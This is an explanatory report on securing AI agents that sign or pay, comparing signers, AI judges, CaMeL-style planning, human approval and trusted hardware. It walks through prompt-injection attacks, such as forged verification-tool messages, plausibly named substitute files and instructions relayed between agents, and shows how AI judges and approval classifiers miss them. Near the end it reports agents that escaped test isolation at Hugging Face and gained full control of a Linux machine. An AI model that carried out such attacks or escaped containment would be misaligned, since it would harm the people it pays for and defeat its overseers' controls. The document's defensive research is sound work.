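| TPM | About 350 ms | 31 seconds, and 67 of 100 requests failed |
| TPM and an AI judge | About 1.4 seconds | Not tested |

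The two columns are not exactly comparable. The load test apparently included the time to open a session with the device, since a single agent using the TPM took 1.3 seconds in that test.

With 20 agents, the TPM became so slow that most agents' sessions reached their 300-second limit before they had finished signing. The signer then refused the remaining requests, so the failures caused delays but produced no bad signatures. The AI judge handled less than one request a second, regardless of how many agents were waiting. A company with 20 busy agents sharing a TPM would need longer sessions or more devices.

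### How much does 0 out of 144 prove?

When none of n independent trials succeeds, a standard upper bound on the true success rate (the top of a 95% Wilson interval) is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For n = 144 this gives an upper bound of 2.6%, as Sambrook and Sovio report. But the 144 trials were not independent, because they were 36 combinations of model and scenario, each run four times at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Counting each combination once raises the upper bound to 9.6%, and counting only the 12 scenarios raises it to 24%.

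Even these bounds matter little here, because the hash check, like the session controls, is a fixed rule. Any weakness in the signer is probably a bug or a route that none of the 12 scenarios used.

The checks were also tested against fewer hostile requests than the total suggests. Without them, the signing attacks failed in 90 of 108 trials because the model did not carry them out. If the models behaved similarly in the protected trials, only about 18 hostile requests reached the checks. The researchers had tried to avoid this by telling every model to follow all instructions without refusing. They also excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which followed the attacker in only 1 of 48 unprotected trials. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the signer, but it makes the 18.1% rate a poor measure of how often agents in general obey hostile instructions. With the fourth model included, the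 rate would be 14.1%.

*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, has a better way to test the policy separately from the model. Its evaluation assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, so a model's good behaviour cannot improve the score. The evaluation replays known attacks against the policy, then uses another AI model to search for a harmful sequence of actions that the policy would allow.

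#### Attackers who adapt

Most of Sambrook and Sovio's attacks used fixed text, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure. *AutoDojo* (2026) instead generates new attacks on AgentDojo's tasks. One of its targets, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, resisted more than 90% of the standard attacks unaided. When PIGuard, a learned filter, was added, none of the standard attacks succeeded, but the generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% of the banking cases.

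Fixed rules have held up better against adaptive attackers. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) applies a policy while a model is generating its actions, so the model cannot produce a forbidden action. The researchers tested this defence against an attacker who knew about it and could try repeatedly. With ideal policies for each task, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four areas. When an AI model selected the policy, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios.

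### Human-written attacks on 14 models

The supplier company relies mainly on a payee list and spending limits. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested these controls on a much larger scale. From March to August 2026, Uchibeke's company ran a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's AI agent into making forbidden payments. He then replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In half of the setups, a fixed check compared each payment with a policy before it went through.

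Three levels of the contest allowed some recipients and forbade others. On these levels, agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check, or about 0.2%, and in none of the 69,297 runs with it. Payments still succeeded in 25,370 of the protected runs. The check refused 187 payment requests, 148 of them because of the recipient.

The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. In 112 of the failures, the attacker had forged a message from the bank's verification tool to make it look as though the tool had already approved the recipient. This worked at least once on seven of the 14 models, but it had no effect on the check, which looked up the recipient itself. Because so many attacks were related, Uchibeke treats each session as one observation, which gives an upper bound of 0.38% for the protected agents.

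Five models never paid a forbidden recipient, even without the check. Uchibeke cautions against relying on one of these models in place of a signer, because the contest does not show the most that attackers can do and because all 14 models still requested payments, at rates of 33% to 40% on a common set of attacks. Nearly all of those requests named permitted recipients.

That reply also shows the main limit of his result. The test counted an attack as successful only if the money went to a recipient outside the list, which is the same condition the check tests for. A score of zero therefore confirms that the check was working and nothing bypassed it. The test did not establish whether the payments to permitted recipients were legitimate, although hostile messages had prompted them. An unwanted payment of €480 to a listed supplier would not have counted as a successful attack.

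Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, and he did not measure how it affects ordinary customers. But he released the data and the scoring program, so others can recalculate the main results.

### Counting lost money instead of broken rules

*Proof-Gated Signing* counted harm whenever money reached the attacker, even if the policy allowed the transfer. Its author wrote 260 scenarios for a simulated blockchain, 140 harmful and 120 legitimate. His signer prevented harm in 131 of the 140 harmful scenarios, compared with 100 for a plain list of permitted contracts and recipients and 81 for a signer that only simulated each transaction in advance.

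Much of the difference came from 50 scenarios in which the attacker changed something after the signer's check. For example, an agent might sell tokens whose creator charges a 1% fee on each transfer. The signer simulates the sale and approves it, and the creator then raises the fee to 90% before the sale goes through. The signer that relied on simulation alone missed all 50 attacks. The full design attaches conditions to the transaction, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive, and the wallet cancels the whole transaction if the result breaks a condition. With this design, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50 scenarios.

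All nine failures involved 20 to 30 small trades, each losing less than the policy's per-transaction limit. The signer also had a total loss budget of $5,000 per session, and it stopped these attacks after the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760. The earlier calculation of maximum losses would predict this result.

The author designed both the signer and the attacks, so the proportion of attacks the signer stopped does not predict its performance elsewhere. An independent audit of an early draft found that the signer counted the full amount sent to a payee as paid, even if the token's creator had taken part of it as a fee. The author fixed this flaw and added attacks that exploit it.

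Even a well-known benchmark can miss harm. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into fixed checks on an agent's tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the checks reduced the attack success rate from over 44% to zero on two models. But some of the injected payments went to known payees instead, which the benchmark did not count. In nine other cases, the agent deleted something on the attacker's instructions. The benchmark also overcounted, reporting that 10.5% of attacks on one model's Slack tasks had succeeded although no malicious tool call had run.

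### What an AI judge misses

To test their AI judge alone, Sambrook and Sovio switched off the hash check and the approval rule. The user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, and the attacker tried to substitute another file:

| Substitute file | Attacks that succeeded without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| `appendix_b.txt` | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

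The judge blocked every attempt to sign the appendix but no attempt to sign the file with the plausible name. The 16 attacks that failed with the judge on failed because the agent did not carry them out. The judge also made no difference when the user's request named no file. It had appeared to do well in an earlier test with `budget_leak.txt`, but it had been instructed to block names containing words such as "leak".

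An AI judge detects requests that look wrong given the information it receives. If an attacker can influence that information, the judge's success against careless attacks is weak evidence that it would catch a careful one. A payment judge that sees only the supplier's name and an invoice reference would have the same weakness.

A stronger model with more information still misses attacks. *Proof-Gated Signing* used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge and showed it the user's task and the decoded transactions. The judge prevented harm in 58.3% of 60 harmful scenarios, compared with 93.3% for the fixed checks. It approved every deposit into a fake "bridge", a service that claims to move money between blockchains, because the requests looked the same as legitimate deposits.

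Adding a simulation of each transaction to the judge's evidence had mixed effects. The judge caught all five attacks that used a fake exchange, up from one. But it also approved all five attacks in which the attacker replaced a contract's code after the simulation, compared with two without the simulation. Those simulations were accurate when they ran, so the judge had good reason to rely on them, but they didn't reflect the later change to the code.

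The judge did detect one danger that the fixed checks could not before signing. It flagged large trades that set no minimum price, which leaves room for others to manipulate the price. It also refused harmless trades for the same reason.

The choice of model matters too. Uchibeke had two models read the records of his tests and identify the forbidden payments. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of them and Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4%. This task was easier than judging a request in advance, because the records showed what had happened.

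### Separating the plan from the data

A signer intervenes late, when the agent has already decided what to request. CaMeL, a 2025 design, tries to prevent untrusted content from influencing that decision. It uses two AI models and an interpreter, a program that carries out a plan step by step:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads untrusted content, such as invoices, but cannot use any tools.
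3. The interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and applies security policies before each tool call.

At the supplier company, the plan might be to read an invoice, extract the amount and request a payment. A sentence hidden in the invoice could not add a step that emails the payroll file to a stranger. It could still make the second model report a false amount, so the company would still need limits. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

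The design reduces performance more when the agent cannot easily plan ahead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model is not allowed to see the screen, so it must plan for every window or notice that might appear. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo's tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

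It also left the agent open to attack. The agent's plan already included a step for clicking cookie notices, so an advertisement could imitate one. The click took the agent to a malicious site, even though the attacker had added no instruction.

#### When agents pass work to each other

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden instruction can take effect as it passes between agents, even when each agent uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database treated the instruction as data, and so did the coordinator. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

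Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a wider test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it and 0.0% with the new version. The 0.2% understates the problem because almost none of the test's attacks used the gap, and an attack designed for it worked. The researchers report that their version completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest for the strongest models.

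### What the rules cost in completed work

These systems restrict different things and the researchers tested them on different tasks, so the table does not rank them. It does show how much the cost can vary:

| Test | What the defence restricts | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Sambrook and Sovio | Which document the agent can sign | 10 of 10 attempted tasks completed |
| *Proof-Gated Signing* | Losses and permissions in a transaction | 117 of 120 scenarios completed |
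| *aiAuthZ* | Who can receive a payment | 80% of tasks completed, down from 100% |
| Muruaga | Combinations of actions | 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Foerster and colleagues | Steps outside a plan made in advance | Up to 57% of leading models' performance |
| *AutoDojo*, testing PIGuard | Content that a learned filter considers hostile | 54.4% of tasks completed, down from 89.5% |

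The fall in the *aiAuthZ* test came from one task, a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which the gateway blocked. The supplier company would have the same problem whenever it bought from a new seller. Both models in the test had already resisted every attack without the gateway, so adding it had no measurable benefit on those tasks.

PIGuard's result shows that a learned filter can also be expensive, so a company does not necessarily complete more work by avoiding fixed rules.

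Ordinary trading fees can also add up over a longer session until the signer refuses legitimate transactions. A separate test in *Proof-Gated Signing* ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each. The signer allowed 183 of the 200 and refused nine because fees had used up the session's loss budget.

The risk also depends on how precisely the user describes the task. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and in 13.9% when the user specified everything. Detailed instructions also make it easier to write a narrow policy or register a hash in advance, so open-ended tasks, which most need protection, are often the hardest to protect with fixed rules.

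### Replication and current models

No one appears to have published an independent replication of Sambrook and Sovio's experiment, although they released their code and the record of every trial. Nor does anyone appear to have published attack tests that combine a hardware keystore with the leading models of late 2026, which do not include the three models in Sambrook and Sovio's main result.

The payment tests included leading models, but the systems' developers ran them, and neither test kept the signing key in hardware. *Proof-Gated Signing* used scripted scenarios and also had Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku operate a wallet in 20 short runs. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange, and Opus also declined two other attacks. But both tried to deposit money into a fake bridge they found in a set of instructions. The signer refused the deposits because the wallet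 would have received nothing in return. It would also have refused a deposit into a genuine bridge unless the owner had added a rule allowing it.

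## When does human approval add protection?

In several of these designs, a person decides requests that fixed rules cannot settle. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype requires a person's decision whenever nobody has registered a hash in advance, although no person judged any requests in their tests. In Ganesan's design, the finance manager's mandate lists the actions that need her fresh approval.

Human approval adds protection only if three conditions hold. The person must see the action that will actually take place, in terms she understands. The agent must be unable to alter what she sees. And her approval must cover only that action.

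### Binding an approval to one payment

Suppose the agent wants to pay the €620 invoice, which is over the €500 limit for payments without approval. In Ganesan's design, the approval would work like this:

1. The signer writes a record of the request. It contains the payment, the bank's name, the bank's one-time challenge, the mandate's hash and a counter.
2. The signer sends a summary of the payment to the manager's phone.
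3. If she agrees, she unlocks her passkey, which signs the hash of the record.
4. The signer adds her signature, signs the record with the agent's key and sends everything to the bank.
5. The bank computes the hash of the record it received and checks both signatures.

If somebody changes €620 to €6,200 after step 3, the hash changes and the manager's signature no longer matches. Nobody can reuse her approval for another payment, because the next record will have a new challenge and counter value. Malware on the agent's machine could request an approval but could not forge one, because the passkey is on the manager's phone.

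Step 2 is the weak point because the manager relies on the summary matching what her passkey signs, as she does when she signs a mandate. It would be safer to send the whole record to her phone and have a program there produce both the summary and the hash. Then a compromised signer could not show her one payment and get her signature on another, but she would have to trust the program on her phone.

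Approvals in ordinary language are much easier to interpret too broadly. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

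### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. No AI agent took part. Bybit's employees used hardware wallets, which kept their keys secret throughout, to approve the transaction that gave the thieves control.

The money was in a smart account that required three approvals. Bybit managed the account through Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers tricked one of Safe's developers earlier that month, took over his computer and stole temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account. They worked during his normal working hours to avoid notice. A forensic report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025) found that they replaced a file on the website on 19 February,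 two days before the theft.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered file did:

1. It checked whether the visitor was using one of Bybit's wallets. For everybody else, the website worked normally.
2. When a Bybit employee approved a routine transfer, it saved a copy of the details and sent a different transaction to the employee's wallet for signing.
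3. After the wallet had signed, it put the original details back, so the next employee also saw a routine transfer.
4. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the hidden transaction themselves.

The hidden transaction, which looked like a transfer of zero tokens, changed the stored address of the account's program. The account then began running the attackers' code, which allowed them to empty it. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from the website two minutes after the attack.

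Each signature covered exactly one transaction, so the binding worked. The employees did not know which transaction it was.

#### What the employees could see

Rivas and colleagues infer that the website displayed the intended transfer. The hardware wallets received the hidden transaction but could display it only as technical fields and long strings of characters. Safeheron, which sells competing wallet technology, writes that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, checked the destination address on the website. His hardware wallet then displayed only some of the transaction's parameters. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* cites his admission that he did not fully check them.

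A careful reader might have noticed that the "operation" field contained 1 instead of the usual 0. The 1 meant the account would run another program's code with its own authority. But Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of this type on 14 January, so even an employee who noticed the 1 might have approved it.

The employees therefore could read only the screen that the attackers controlled, not the protected one. The supplier company needs a single screen that is both readable and protected. *What Is Clear Signing*, from the hardware wallet seller Ledger, describes a wallet screen that is driven directly by the security chip and that malware on a computer or phone cannot alter. An ordinary phone offers less protection, but an attacker who controls the agent's machine would still have to break into the phone.

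Making transactions readable is harder for a general-purpose account than for a supplier payment, because the wallet has to know what each program on the blockchain does with the data it receives. In May 2026, a group that included the Ethereum Foundation (2026) launched Clear Signing, an open standard meant to address this. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* explains that anyone can submit a description that turns a type of transaction into plain language. Independent reviewers vouch for the descriptions, and each wallet decides which sources to trust. These sources become part of the trusted computing base, because a false description could mislead people much as Safe's altered website did.

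A fixed rule might have stopped the theft without anybody reading the data. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks transactions against a policy. The check would have to run before the wallets signed, because the account accepted the transaction from anyone who had the signatures. The policy could have allowed only plain transfers to Bybit's own addresses, plus a short list of programs for unusual cases like the one in January.

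### How people answer repeated prompts

The manager may stop reading the display even if it is accurate and readable. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, gives a figure of 97%. Neither post includes the number of prompts counted.

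Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, though many of those users may just want the work done differently.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measures attention more directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. (Testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.)

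The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, testers caught six. Adding a person behind the classifier would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so both seem to have had trouble with the same commands.

These results probably overstate the problem for a finance manager. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a payment to a named supplier is easier to understand than a shell command. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Ganesan writes that user studies are still needed to show whether people would carefully review the prompts in his design.

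People who tire of prompts may also switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned on a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Choosing which requests to escalate

Suppose the supplier company grows and raises its limits, and its agent now makes 200 payment requests a day. If the manager reviews every request for 30 seconds, she needs

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes.

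If the signer asks her only about payments to new payees, and there are four of these a day, she needs two minutes.

Asking less often may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. But the company can use some of the time it saves to check the four requests properly. Ten minutes for each, or 40 minutes in total, would be long enough to call each new supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

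Nobody now looks at the other 196 payments before they go out. The signer still checks the payees and limits, but no person would notice an inflated invoice, a bill paid twice or a payment the company does not owe. The company would have to find these mistakes afterwards by comparing its payments with its orders and deliveries.

It could also escalate large payments. If the threshold is €500 per payment, the agent can avoid it by splitting the €620 invoice into two payments. A threshold of €500 per supplier per day would catch this, because the second payment brings the supplier's total to €620. A threshold over a longer period would catch slower splitting, but it would also send the manager more legitimate payments.

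Software developers make similar choices. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking each review himself when Claude Code reviews another person's code on his behalf.

### Last safeguard or weak link?

The case for human approval is strongest when nobody can say in advance what the agent should sign, for example when it has to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. Sambrook and Sovio insist that their rule requiring a person's approval in such cases must stay on in real use, because without it the only remaining check would be an unreliable AI judge.

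They also compare their design with a much simpler one, in which a hardware device holds the key and a person approves every signature. For documents that nobody can specify in advance, their design still sends a person every request that the judge does not block. Its main advantage is that documents with a registered hash need no approval.

Critics answer that a safeguard adds little protection if people routinely click through it. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites the 93% approval rate to argue that the human is not a meaningful control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is less dismissive and, under its "human weak link" principle, calls for designing systems with such mistakes in mind.

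Approval can also shift blame to the person who gave it. After the Bybit theft, investigators traced the malicious code to Safe's systems. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that they found no break-in at Bybit itself. But a person familiar with the matter told CoinDesk (2025) that the theft would have failed if Bybit had not "blind signed" the transaction, meaning approved it without fully knowing its contents. Both accounts can be true, but blaming employees does little to prevent another theft if their wallets still display unreadable data. Rivas and colleagues advise designers to expect blind signing.

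A passkey approval could make such disputes worse for the supplier company's manager. The log would prove that she approved a particular payment, but not that her phone displayed it correctly or that she had any way to judge it.

Human approval is most useful when the approver has information the signer lacks. If the payment is for chairs, she may remember that the company never ordered any, or she can ask the colleague who would have ordered them. If she only compares an account number with the approved list, she repeats a check that the signer does faster and without getting tired.

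### Timeouts, limits and second approvers

If the manager does not answer, the signer has to treat her silence as a refusal, as Sambrook and Sovio's prototype does. Otherwise an attacker could send a request at night and wait for it to be approved by default. A genuine bill may then go unpaid while she is on holiday, so the company needs a deputy. Approvals should also expire. In Ganesan's design, the bank's challenge is part of what the manager signs, so if the challenge expires before she answers, the signer has to ask her again with a new one.

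An attacker can also flood the approver with requests so that she starts approving them without looking. Sambrook and Sovio cite research that classes this approval fatigue as a type of attack. Their prototype does not yet limit the number of requests, but they plan to add a limit for each session. They also plan to have it refuse a request outright if the judge is unsure and the operator has registered a hash.

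Claude Code's auto mode has a related limit. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person has to take over. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anybody, the program ends instead. The supplier company could similarly suspend its agent after the manager rejects three requests in a day. Once the agent reaches such a limit, the signer should refuse further requests that need approval. An attacker could trigger the limit to delay a real payment to a new supplier, but a delay usually costs less than a theft.

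Requiring a second approver helps if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each person misses a bad request with probability m, independently of the others. Then the chance that all k of them miss it is

mᵏ.

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, two independent approvers would catch about 25% and three about 35%. If each person missed only 20%, two would catch 96%. So a second approver adds much more protection when both are careful. The gain may be smaller than these figures suggest if each relies on the other to do the checking.

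Bybit required three approvals, but they were far from independent because all the approvers used the same compromised website (Trail of Bits, *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025). If the supplier company wants two people to approve large payments, they should use separate devices and, if possible, different software. They should also check different records. The manager might compare the payment with the invoice, while a colleague in the warehouse confirms that the goods arrived.

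## Can the trusted component itself be broken?

Two careful approvers cannot protect the supplier company if somebody has replaced the program that checks their approvals. That program is part of the trusted computing base. If the company runs its signer in a TEE on a rented server, the signer's guarantee depends on seven parts:

| Part | What an attacker who controls it could do | What might still limit the damage |
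|---|---|---|
| Signer's code | Get signatures on payments that the policy forbids | The bank's own limits |
| Policy and its data | Add a payee, raise a limit or reset the day's total | A signer that demands the owner's signature on every change |
| Operating system or hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) | Read the memory of any ordinary program, and stop or restart the signer | The TEE, if it works |
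| Processor and its maker | Read the key inside the TEE or forge an attestation | A second signer on different hardware |
| Attestation checker | Have the payment key released to a fake signer | A key generated inside the TEE, which nobody needs to release |
| Build process | Add hidden code to a signer whose source code looks harmless | Reproducible builds |
| Administrators | Change any of the other parts they have access to | A second person's approval for each change |

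IPTF's threat model for TEE signers covers most of these parts. It also covers the registry of approved signers, because an attacker who can edit the registry could get the bank to accept a signer that the company never approved.

Any one failure can defeat the signer's guarantee, so the risks add up. If each of the seven parts independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. Perfect signer code would reduce this only to about 5.9%.

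### Attacks that designers leave out

The kernel decides which memory each program can read, so a signer that runs as an ordinary program has no defence against an attacker who controls the kernel. Its designers have to assume that no attacker does, and Jin and colleagues make this assumption for *CapSeal*. *AgentKernel* also relies on the ordinary kernel to keep programs apart, although Zou and colleagues call it an operating system for agents.

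A TEE removes the need to trust the kernel, but its designers make other assumptions. *CCX* (2026), a design for running programs written for Intel's SGX on Arm processors, excludes hardware attacks from its threat model and relies on a trusted monitor that can read the protected memory. According to *TDXRay* (2026), most deployments of protected virtual machines also exclude leaks through the processor's observable behaviour from their threat models, leaving application developers to deal with them.

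Physical attacks are hard to resist without special hardware, but a hosting company can reduce the risk by locking its doors and vetting its staff. Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is reasonable if someone actually takes these precautions.

Leaving out the kernel is riskier when the agent runs on the signer's machine. The agent can run commands there all day, and one of them might exploit a flaw that gives it administrator rights. What it could do next depends on where the key is:

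- If the key is in the signer's memory, the agent can copy it.
- If the key is in a TPM, the agent can't copy it but may be able to take the PIN and request any signature, bypassing the three payment rules.
- If the key and the policy are both in a TEE, the agent can only send requests that the policy checks, unless the TEE also has a flaw.
- If the signer is on another machine, the agent has gained nothing against it directly.

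The flaw may also be in the hardware. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* describes an attack that corrupts a graphics card's memory by accessing it repeatedly. Researchers used it to gain kernel-level access to Linux without physical access to the machine. A company that runs its own AI model on a vulnerable card should therefore keep the signer on a different machine. Restricting which memory the card can reach also helps. Sims reports no known attacks outside research.

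### Physical attacks on TEEs

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that broke a TEE's memory protection, its attestation or both. Each used a small device placed between the processor and the memory.

The devices were cheap. KU Leuven put the cost of the Battering RAM device at less than €50. SecurityWeek quotes the WireTap researchers as saying their equipment is easy to buy online. The equipment for *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cost under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The parts for the *DDRop* device (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) cost $159.

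The table shows the results. SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | What failed on Intel | What failed on AMD | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory | Protection of SEV memory | Intel: out of scope, with partial protection on newer processors |
| WireTap | SGX attestation | Not the target | Intel: out of scope |
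| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX attestation | Secrecy of a signing key under SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| DDRop | Secrecy and integrity of TDX memory, and attestation | More limited effects on SEV-SNP | Both: outside their threat models |

The attacker needs physical access to the server. For DDRop, one brief visit is enough, but the attacker must also control the server's software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or a government with a legal order could get physical access.

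#### What a forged attestation allows

The AMD result in TEE.fail is closest to the supplier company's situation, because the researchers extracted a signing key from a protected virtual machine. But broken attestation could affect more customers. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had the latest updates and Intel's fully trusted status. They could then produce valid attestations for code running without protection. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that this lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware.

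An attacker could therefore break into their own server without going near the company's. If the company's key service releases the payment key to any genuine Intel processor running the right code, the attacker could request the key with a forged attestation. The company can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that it knows are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks.

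#### Why the makers have not fixed it

Intel said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was not meant to stop an attacker with this kind of physical access. It did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that the new research did not change its position. AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave a similar answer to DDRop.

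A software update could not easily remove the weakness. These processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeated data. They also can't check whether the data they read back is current. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the encryption would require new hardware. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with each write, but Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version dropped such protections so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

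Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection against Battering RAM. That mode would not fully stop DDRop, because an attacker could still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine.

The makers are open about these limits, but many customers use a TEE because they don't trust whoever runs the server. For the supplier company, these attacks add little to the danger of a hostile invoice, because the company's agent cannot open a server and install a circuit board. They matter much more if the company wants protection from its hosting provider.

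### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks in 2026 required no physical access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who controlled the host run their own code inside a protected virtual machine and recover a private signing key from a single faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had released updates for most affected processors in 2025.

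In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. *Mior* (2026) then achieved the same results through the same part of the processor, the links that carry data between its components. A separate attack, *SKYFALL*, let privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines.

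Fixes for such flaws can take months to reach customers. AMD lists firmware for Mior and a processor update for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. But according to The Hacker News (2026), AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. The server makers then have to release the firmware, and the hosting company has to install it.

#### When an update does not restore trust

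Attestation normally includes the version of the processor's security firmware, so a customer can refuse to use a server with an old, vulnerable version. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that an attacker who broke an old version could not pretend to be running a new one. In simplified form, each version i has a secret sᵢ, and the secrets form a chain that starts from a root secret in the chip:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

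Version 10 can compute version 9's secret by hashing its own, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash to find version 11's. An attacker who takes over version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. With it, an attacker can compute every version's secret and forge an attestation for any version. The attack uses only software, but the attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware. AMD acknowledged the flaw behind the first stage of the attack and issued a security notice.

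After such an attack, an up-to-date version number proves nothing on these processors. The company could configure its key service to reject the whole generation of processors. IPTF advises against using a TEE if a key has to stay safe for longer than the hardware will.

### Would a capable agent find a way out?

All these software attacks start with control of the host, which an agent might gain by itself. That would support the critics who expect capable agents to defeat any barrier, an objection that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers. These critics can cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale and one that none of its earlier models had reached.

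The paper responds that the break-in exposed gaps in particular barriers, not a failure of barriers in general. Mediation was incomplete because the agents could reach the internet through a shared service, which also let them communicate between supposedly isolated test runs. The paper adds that containment is especially difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

A signer can be much narrower. The supplier company's signer might accept only a supplier's number, an amount in cents and a request number, all of fixed length. With 200 suppliers and amounts up to €500, there are

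200 × 50,000 = 10,000,000

valid combinations of supplier and amount. At one millisecond each, a tester could check them all against a given daily total in less than three hours. Nobody could do the same for a sandbox that runs any program the agent writes. The tester would still need to check malformed requests and requests that arrive together, but a signer gives an attacker far fewer things to try.

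#### Where the reply falls short

The reply doesn't cover everything that happened in July. Axios reports that the agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the shared service and a recently disclosed flaw that gave them full control of a Linux machine. If a signer had been running on that machine as an ordinary program, the agents could have bypassed its narrow interface and read its memory.

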